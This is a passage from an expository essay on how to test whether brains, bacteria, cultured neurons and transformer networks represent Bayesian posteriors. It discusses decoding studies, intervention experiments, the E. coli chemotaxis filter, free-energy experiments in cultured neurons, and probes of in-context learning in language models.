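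A decoder can be well calibrated even if the brain has no access to the decoder's uncertainty. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* reports that a decoder estimating numbers from scans of the human parietal cortex made larger errors when its posterior was broader (a correlation of 0.33). This shows that the decoder's uncertainty reflected the quality of the scans. Linking it to the brain's uncertainty requires relating it to what people do.

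Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the mistake the "readout fallacy" and demonstrate it in artificial networks, where an experimenter can calculate the correct posterior and see every unit. In 2017, Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma had trained ordinary networks to combine two noisy cues without giving them any information about probabilities. They then froze a trained network and connected its middle layer to a new network that received a third cue. Together, the two networks performed optimally, which suggested that the middle layer held a posterior. But a middle layer that only copied its inputs would have passed the same test, because the new network could have done all the inference itself.

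Kalburge and Lengyel therefore measured how well one decoder could recover the correct posterior from the middle layer, and how well another could recover the original inputs. A layer that has computed a posterior can discard the rest of the input information, as the cell that stores log odds discards the order of its readings. A decoder could recover the posterior well from the trained networks, but the networks kept about as much information about the inputs as a plain copy did. When tested outside the training range, some networks gave the right average but a fixed width, like the filter that always moves 62% of the way towards a new reading.

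The middle layer had 200 units and the input only 100, so spare capacity could have caused this. A further test used networks with memory, trained to track a moving hidden state over 40 steps with 13 units. These networks estimated the state accurately, but their posteriors were harder to decode than those of a simple network that kept the last 13 readings. Cutting the memory to 5 units did not make the posteriors easier to decode.

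Requiring a system to discard information is debatable, because a brain may need the details for a later task. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for a weaker kind of representation that keeps the details, provided that a linear readout can extract the posterior. The networks did not consistently form this kind of representation either. This result is compatible with Wentworth's theorem about memory, because the theorem assumes a varied set of later tasks and the networks were trained on only one. So these experiments show that a network can perform well without forming posteriors. They don't establish what would make a network form them.

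Walker and colleagues propose four criteria that help to distinguish a representation of uncertainty from a coincidental correlation. *Sensitivity* means that neural activity changes with uncertainty. *Specificity* means that it still does so when we hold other things fixed, such as contrast. *Invariance* means that irrelevant changes don't affect it, for example whether the uncertainty is about a shape or a colour. *Functionality* means that the activity affects behaviour. They find that researchers who start from a particular neural code rarely test invariance, and those who favour sampling rarely test functionality. They also point out that claims about representation are causal, but the methods used to test them are mostly correlational.

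The best evidence on causes comes from experiments that change neurons' activity. In 2014, Christopher Fetsch, Roozbeh Kiani, William Newsome and Michael Shadlen had monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, and sometimes let them take a smaller, certain reward instead. Electrically stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to one direction changed both the monkeys' choices and how often they took the certain reward, nearly as extra motion in that direction would have. Confidence therefore kept its normal relation to the evidence even though the evidence was artificial. In the same year, Armin Lak and colleagues temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward. The rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer followed their chances of being right. Paul Masset and colleagues later found neurons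 in this area that tracked confidence whether the rats were judging smells or sounds, and Walker and colleagues count that study as meeting all four criteria.

These interventions meet the condition about use much better than any decoder does, but they concern confidence in a choice between two options, which is a single number. Nobody has changed the width of a decoded distribution in visual cortex without moving its centre, then checked whether the animal's category boundary moves out from 6.3 degrees towards 13.4 degrees.

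### A filter in a swimming bacterium

*Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it has to judge from changes over time whether it is heading towards food. In 2021, Kento Nakamura and Tetsuya Kobayashi worked out the ideal way to make this judgement and found that it has the same equations as the standard biochemical model of the cell's sensing network.

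Their ideal observer has two hypotheses, that the cell is swimming up a gradient and that it is swimming down. It stores the log odds, ℓ, on "up". If the cell switches direction at random at rate *r* in both directions, the log odds change at a rate of

evidence from the latest signal − *r*(e^ℓ − e^−ℓ).

The second term is the prediction step of Bayesian filtering. It pulls the belief back towards 0.5 because the cell may have turned. With *r* at 0.5 per second and no new evidence, a belief of 0.9 would fall to 0.65 after one second.

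The cell has a counterpart for each part of the equation. Its receptors switch between an active and an inactive form, and food molecules make the inactive form more likely.

| In the ideal filter | In the biochemical model |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a rising concentration | More food molecules bind to the receptors |
| Log odds on swimming up | Energy difference between the receptors' two forms |
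| Probability of swimming down | Fraction of receptors that are active |
| Return to 0.5 as old evidence goes stale | Methylation, a slow chemical change that returns the receptors to their usual activity |

This is more impressive than the wire from receptor to gene because the match covers a history of signals, not just the latest one. Nakamura and Kobayashi also reproduced a nonlinear response curve measured in real cells. The condition about use is easy to check because biologists know each step from receptor activity to turning. Active receptors switch on an enzyme, which starts a chain of reactions that makes the cell tumble, so a cell that is "probably going the wrong way" turns more often.

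Detection and memory are partly separate in the cell. One set of proteins detects food and another adds or removes the chemical groups, so a mutation can make the cell forget faster without changing how strongly it responds to a new signal. In Bayesian terms, such a mutation would change the assumed rate of turning but not the likelihood.

The equivalence is between two models, though, and the filter is optimal only in a world with two directions and an exponentially rising concentration, whereas a real cell swims at any angle. An older explanation of the same equations involves no inference. The network returns to its usual activity at any steady concentration, which keeps it sensitive to small changes over a huge range of concentrations. Both explanations concern the same dynamics, so measuring the dynamics more precisely cannot decide between them. Comparing the network with the cell's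 environment could help. If the Bayesian account explains why the network has this form, strains that turn more often should evolve faster methylation, by an amount that the filter predicts.

In 2024, Henry Mattingly and colleagues measured how much information the network carries about changing concentrations and found about a hundredth of what an ideal sensor would get by registering every arriving molecule. The filter may still make optimal use of its signal, but only if we count the cell's own noise as part of the problem.

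### Neurons in a dish

The researchers who studied bacteria started from an ideal filter and found it in a biochemical model. Takuya Isomura, Hideaki Shimazaki and Karl Friston (2022) instead started from a broad class of simple neural networks, in which activity and connection strengths both change to lower the same cost, and showed that this cost can be rewritten as variational free energy. Their argument relies on the complete class theorem, which guarantees that a wide range of optimal behaviour can be described as Bayesian under some prior.

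One neuron shows how the rewriting works. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, given by

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* × input + *h*)),

where *w* is the strength of its connection and *h* is its excitability. Set *w* to 2.23 and *h* to −2.64. The output is then 0.40 for an input of 1 and 0.07 for an input of 0, which are the bacterium's two posteriors. We can read *w* as a comparison of likelihoods, and *h* as containing the prior.

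But two numbers cannot determine a prior and two likelihoods. The same neuron is equally Bayesian for a world in which food is near 30% of the time and the receptor fires with probability 0.93 if food is near and 0.60 if it is not. To identify the prior, Isomura and colleagues assume that excitability depends on the connection strengths in a particular way, and they attribute the rest of the excitability to the prior.

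In 2023, Isomura, Kiyoshi Kotani, Yasuhiko Jimbo and Friston grew networks of rat cortical neurons on electrodes and stimulated them with patterns that came from two hidden sources. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers used data from only the first ten sessions to predict how the connections and responses would change in the rest. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the learning, which the researchers interpreted as the effect of altered priors.

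Predicting 90 sessions from 10 is a serious test, because the cultures could have behaved differently. But the free energy is the network's cost function in different notation, so a scientist who had never heard of Bayes could fit the same network equations to the same ten sessions and make identical predictions. The success therefore supports this model of how connections change over other models of how they change, but it can't support the Bayesian description over the same equations described without Bayes. A real competitor would be a different learning rule. Since the electrodes driven by one source tend to fire together, many rules that strengthen connections between cells that are active together would also produce neurons that prefer one source.

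The drug results also have an ordinary explanation. Neurons that are too excitable respond to almost everything and so lose their preference, and neurons that are not excitable enough hardly respond. One could test whether excitability acts as a prior by changing how often a source is active. If the source went from being active in half the trials to a fifth, the neurons' excitability should fall by 1.39, the change in the log odds.

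*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (Mayama, Akita and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, similar experiment, run 27 times on 12 cultures, again with two sources, 32 stimulating electrodes and 100 sessions. Responses again became more selective, so the learning seems to be robust. The paper also reports that free energy fell and that "Bayesian surprise", the distance between the beliefs before and after each stimulus, rose. But the calculations rely on the assumption that the culture is equivalent to a Bayesian network. Bayesian surprise also correlated strongly (0.78) with the spread of the neurons' responses, so it may add little to that simpler measure.

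The task leaves little uncertainty to represent. When only the first source is active, half the electrodes each fire with probability 0.75 and the other half with probability 0.25. Someone who knew these numbers, and knew that exactly one source was active, could combine all 32 electrodes and be more than 90% sure which source it was on all but about 1 trial in 170. A culture that learned to tell the sources apart would therefore do as well as one that tracked probabilities. The experiments are good evidence of learning in a dish, but they barely test the condition about uncertainty. A version with eight electrodes, or with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, would be more informative.

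### Sequence models with a known posterior

With artificial networks, researchers can create the world the network learns from, so they can calculate the right belief at each moment. Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

In 2024, Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, whose hidden state changes at random and affects what appears next. They looked in the networks' activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, for an ideal observer's beliefs, which are the probabilities it would assign to each hidden state after seeing a sequence. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs reached after all possible sequences can form a fractal. A linear map from the activations reproduced this fractal.

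Decoding such a belief is sometimes unsurprising. In the bacterium's world, the probability that the receptor fires next is 0.3 + 0.5 × (the probability that food will be near), so any network that predicts the next reading correctly already contains the belief. Stronger evidence came from a process in which different beliefs give the same prediction for the next item but different predictions for later ones. The activations still largely distinguished these beliefs, so the network had kept information that was useless for its next prediction, as an ideal filter must.

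In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski, Paul Riechers, Daniel Filan and Shai reported that a transformer's first layer processes all the earlier items at once, rather than updating step by step as a filter does. It adds up a separate contribution from each item, which produces a distorted version of the correct beliefs, and later layers improve it. Their equations predicted the distortion in detail. Researchers can write down the mechanism of this approximate inference, which they cannot do for any brain area.

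In 2025, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra compared transformers directly with exact posteriors. In one task, a secret code pairs every symbol in a list with a different partner. If the list has 20 symbols and the network has seen 12 pairs, 8 partners remain equally likely for the next symbol, so a correct prediction has an uncertainty of 3 bits. The 20 symbols allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many for the network to store. The transformers matched the correct uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit, while networks of similar size without attention did far worse.

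A list of stored answers could not have done this, so the result is stronger than the behavioural matches in people. It is less surprising than it sounds, though, because training rewards accurate probabilities, and the most accurate probabilities are the Bayesian ones. Testing whether a network has the prior implied by its training requires cases where different priors give different answers. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) created such cases by training transformers to fit straight lines and similar relations from examples. If the training included only slopes of 1 and 3, and new examples suggested 2.6, an observer with the training prior would answer almost 3. Networks trained on few relations behaved like this. Once the training set was varied enough, though still finite, networks behaved as if *any* relation was possible. This made them better at new problems, but it departed from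 Bayesian inference under their training prior.

### A test that needs no prior

Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes (2024) found a way to test whether large language models behave like Bayesians without knowing their priors. The test applies to exchangeable data, where the order of observations does not matter, such as tosses of one coin. A Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions after the next observation.

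The machine that counts heads and tails shows why. At counts of 6 and 3, its probability of heads is 0.667. This rises to 0.70 if heads comes next and falls to 0.60 if tails does. The average, weighted by the machine's current probabilities, is 0.667 × 0.70 + 0.333 × 0.60 = 0.667, which equals its current probability of heads, as Bayesian updating requires. If a predictor also starts at 0.667 but moves to 0.9 after heads and 0.5 after tails, the average is 0.77. Its expected next probability is higher than its current one, and no prior can make that consistent.

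Falck, Wang and Holmes found that the language models they tested failed this check in several settings, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. They concluded that the models' learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. That conclusion depends on the models treating the data as exchangeable, meaning that order doesn't matter. Text contains many sequences where it does, and a Bayesian who suspected that the coin had streaks could properly fail the check. The test rules out every prior over coins with independent flips, but not every Bayesian reading.

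Studies from 2025 give mixed evidence. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave language models coin tosses and found that the models started with biased expectations but, with enough tosses, updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They attributed most of the remaining error to bad priors. Leon Chlon and colleagues traced failures of the averaging rule to the signals that tell a transformer where each item stands in the sequence. Averaging predictions over different orders of the same data brought them much closer to the Bayesian ones. Like the defence of the free energy principle as a claim about averages, this result may not hold for a single answer, which a model gives after seeing the data in only one order.

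Correct predictions also don't show how the network uses its internal states. More generally, Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that a correct posterior does not by itself prove that a system uses the underlying state in all the ways we claim, or that it believes what the state expresses. We can test how an artificial network uses a state by changing it. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a transformer trained on Othello moves. They decoded the board from its activations, altered the activations to represent a different board, and found that its predicted moves changed to match. The moves fully determine the board, so the experiment shows that the network uses its representation of the board but doesn't test whether it uses probabilities.

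Eric Bigelow and colleagues (2025) came closer to the combination we need. They steered language models by adding a fixed pattern to the activations, and also varied the number of examples in the prompt. Their model treats steering as a change in the prior and the examples as evidence, so the two effects should add up in log odds. Suppose that, without examples, steering raises the probability of a behaviour from 0.2 to 0.5, which adds 1.39 to the log odds. If the examples alone would raise it from 0.2 to 0.4, steering and examples together should raise it to 0.73. The predictions fitted the language models' behaviour well, including sudden switches when both influences were strong. This is the same kind of test as changing the protein's starting level, but on an artificial network, and it still measures the belief through the model's behaviour. The equivalent for the small transformers would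 be to shift their activations from one point in the triangle of beliefs to another, and check that their predictions for the next item and all later ones become those of an observer with the new belief.
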